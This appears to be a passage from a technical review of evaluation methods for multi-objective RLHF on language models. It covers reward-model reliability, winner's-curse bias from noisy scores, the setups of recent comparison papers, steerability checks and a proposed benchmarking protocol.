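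High accuracy on a standard test doesn't make a reward model safe to use as the only judge. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that scored quite differently on the true reward.

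A new reward model or an AI judge is a better check than the reward model used in training, but either may share that model's biases. Human ratings are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, though collecting them for every method, seed and weight vector is expensive.

### Keeping the best of several noisy points

Measurement error also makes fronts look better than they are. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each one's measured average score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking policy appears about 0.15 better than it is.

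With two objectives, the errors can make a trade-off appear where none exists. If the errors on the two scores are independent, on average 2.9 of the ten identical policies will look undominated. On a graph, these policies form a downward-sloping front, and a developer might conclude that one is the "safe" version and another the "helpful" one.

When the policies differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of ten policies appears about 0.22 above the average, and half of that is real. They tested the effect on models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each version that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final version's score overstated its accuracy on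 new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows how random error in solutions' scores affects a measure of a whole front. The measure averages the utility of the best-looking solution over many possible users, and lower values are better. Branke added increasing amounts of random error to the scores of a fixed set of solutions.

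| Size of error | Usual measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 |

The usual measure improves as the measurements get noisier, because it counts scores inflated by luck as if they were accurate. In the corrected version, each user still chooses by the noisy scores, but the measure counts the true utility of that choice. Branke leaves a similar correction for hypervolume to future work.

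Nobody knows the true utility of a language model, but a developer can estimate it by choosing policies on one set of prompts and scoring them on another. Hayes and colleagues give the same advice for MORL, where an algorithm's own value estimates may be biased. Rerunning a simulator usually costs little compared with collecting new human ratings. Testing on more prompts also reduces the error. If the error of 0.1 came from 100 prompts, 1,600 prompts would reduce it to 0.025.

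### What two recent comparisons tested

Two papers from 2026 give a fairly detailed account of their tests, which makes it possible to see what even careful comparisons leave open.

| | Lee and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Training reward models; new ones as a check on harmlessness and helpfulness | Training rewards; on HelpSteer, also 15 qualities left out of training |
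| Training seeds | 5 | 5 for school maths, 3 for HelpSteer |
| Weight vectors tested | 11 for two objectives, 13 for three | 20 for school maths, 50 for HelpSteer, 100 for safety |
| KL penalty | Same β as the other PPO methods | β of 0.01 for school maths, none for HelpSteer |
| Compute | Unequal, reported in GPU-hours | Unequal, with one comparison at a similar number of runs |

Neither paper bases its main comparison on AI judges or human raters. Some other papers add an AI judge, as Gupta and colleagues did for MO-ODPO. MORL papers can test weights more finely. For two objectives, *C-MORL* uses steps of 0.01 between weights, which gives 101 weight vectors.

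Kim and colleagues choose their portfolios on one set of weight vectors and test them on another, which guards against a portfolio that happens to suit the first set. On HelpSteer, though, they use the same 100 prompts for both choosing and testing, so a policy that scores well on those prompts by chance will still look better in the final test. Their main error bars reflect only the choice of test weights, although they analyse differences between training seeds separately.

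One of their measures is the percentage of the best achievable value that a portfolio loses at its worst weight vector. This percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A value of 0.9 is 10% below a best value of 1, but if every score were one point higher, the loss would be only 5%. For HelpSteer, they set the starting model's average score to zero, which makes the percentage useful there because it is roughly the share of the possible improvement that a user loses.

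Methods trained with the same β can still end up at different KL divergences from the reference model. Lee and colleagues explain that a specialist trains on its reward at full weight, whereas a conditioned policy trained on two rewards with evenly drawn weights gives each an average weight of one half. For any behaviour that the conditioned policy doesn't adapt to the weights, the same β therefore penalises divergence twice as heavily, relative to the reward, as it does for the specialist. Wen and colleagues say methods should ideally be compared at equal KL divergence, but they find divergence hard to control, so they use identical training settings instead. A practical alternative is to save checkpoints and plot each policy's score against its divergence, as Gao and colleagues did for single rewards.

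Results also depend on who runs the method. Gupta and colleagues reported a wide front for MO-ODPO, but when Lee and colleagues tested it, the front was still collapsed after four epochs. Lee and colleagues used a smaller model and trained only an adapter, and they attribute the collapse to their setup rather than to the method. They also ran Bone Soups without its last step, because the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they add uncertainty to the published ranking that its small error bars don't include.

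### Whether a weight gives users what they meant

A conditioned policy can have a good front and still give users the wrong trade-offs. Suppose a model can produce both policies in Q but gives each user the wrong one: (0.1, 0.9) to users who put more weight on objective 1, and (0.9, 0.1) to the rest. This swap doesn't change its hypervolume. Expected utility stays at 0.7 if we assume each user gets the best policy in the set for them, but drops to 0.3 if we use the policy each user actually gets. Only the second calculation measures *steerability*, how well the model follows the requested trade-off.

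Theory provides another check, which doesn't require knowing the true front. Let w and w′ be two weights on objective 1, with w′ larger, and let V and V′ be the average scores of the best policies for each. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights. Adding the two inequalities, in which any KL penalties cancel, gives

(w′ − w) · [(V₁′ − V₂′) − (V₁ − V₂)] ≥ 0

Raising the weight on objective 1 should never lower the training reward for objective 1 minus the training reward for objective 2. If this difference falls by more than measurement error, the model has not learned to follow the weights properly.

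A narrow range of behaviour is harder to judge, because the model may be ignoring the weights or the objectives may barely conflict. Lee and colleagues report the difference between the weighted scores at the best-served and worst-served weights, and warn that it can be small when the model ignores the weights. On the starting model's responses, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of pairs the same way, while one pair of summary rewards agreed on 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With those two summary rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weight, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

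None of this shows that users get what they intended. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and enters weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting policy may behave quite differently from what that person wanted, because the effect of a weight also depends on the units of the rewards, the strength of the penalty and the responses available. A high weighted score can't reveal this mismatch, because its calculation assumes that the stated weights are correct.

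### A shared benchmark and a protocol

In 2025, Kong and colleagues called for a common benchmark of MORL methods on language models to show which methods suit competing objectives and which suit correlated ones. Their eight criteria are performance for a user's preferences, Pareto optimality, resources needed for training, resources needed for inference, stability across seeds, ease of adapting to new preferences, ease of adding objectives, and how well each objective's contribution can be explained. The list covers resource use well, but it relies on hypervolume to measure Pareto optimality and includes no separate check on the reward models.

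The evidence supports a protocol along these lines:

1. Choose the weight vectors and reference points before training. Use separate prompts for training, for choosing policies and for the final test.
2. Score the starting model's responses and count how often the objectives agree on which of two responses is better. This gives an idea of how wide a front to expect.
3. Give every method the same compute, including the compute for tuning, and train it with several seeds. Five seeds clearly separated MAESTRO from Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, but not on summaries, where their hypervolumes were 1.478 and 1.470.
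4. Record the KL divergence of every policy and compare methods at similar values.
5. Run the final test with reward models that played no part in training, and have people rate a sample of the responses. Include harmless prompts, so that needless refusals count against a model.
6. Publish the scores of every policy as gains over the starting model. Report hypervolume from at least two reference points, along with the average and worst weighted scores at the requested weights.
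7. Include a random choice between single-objective specialists as a baseline.
8. Ask some users to state their weights, then show them unlabelled responses from several settings and record how often they prefer the setting they asked for.
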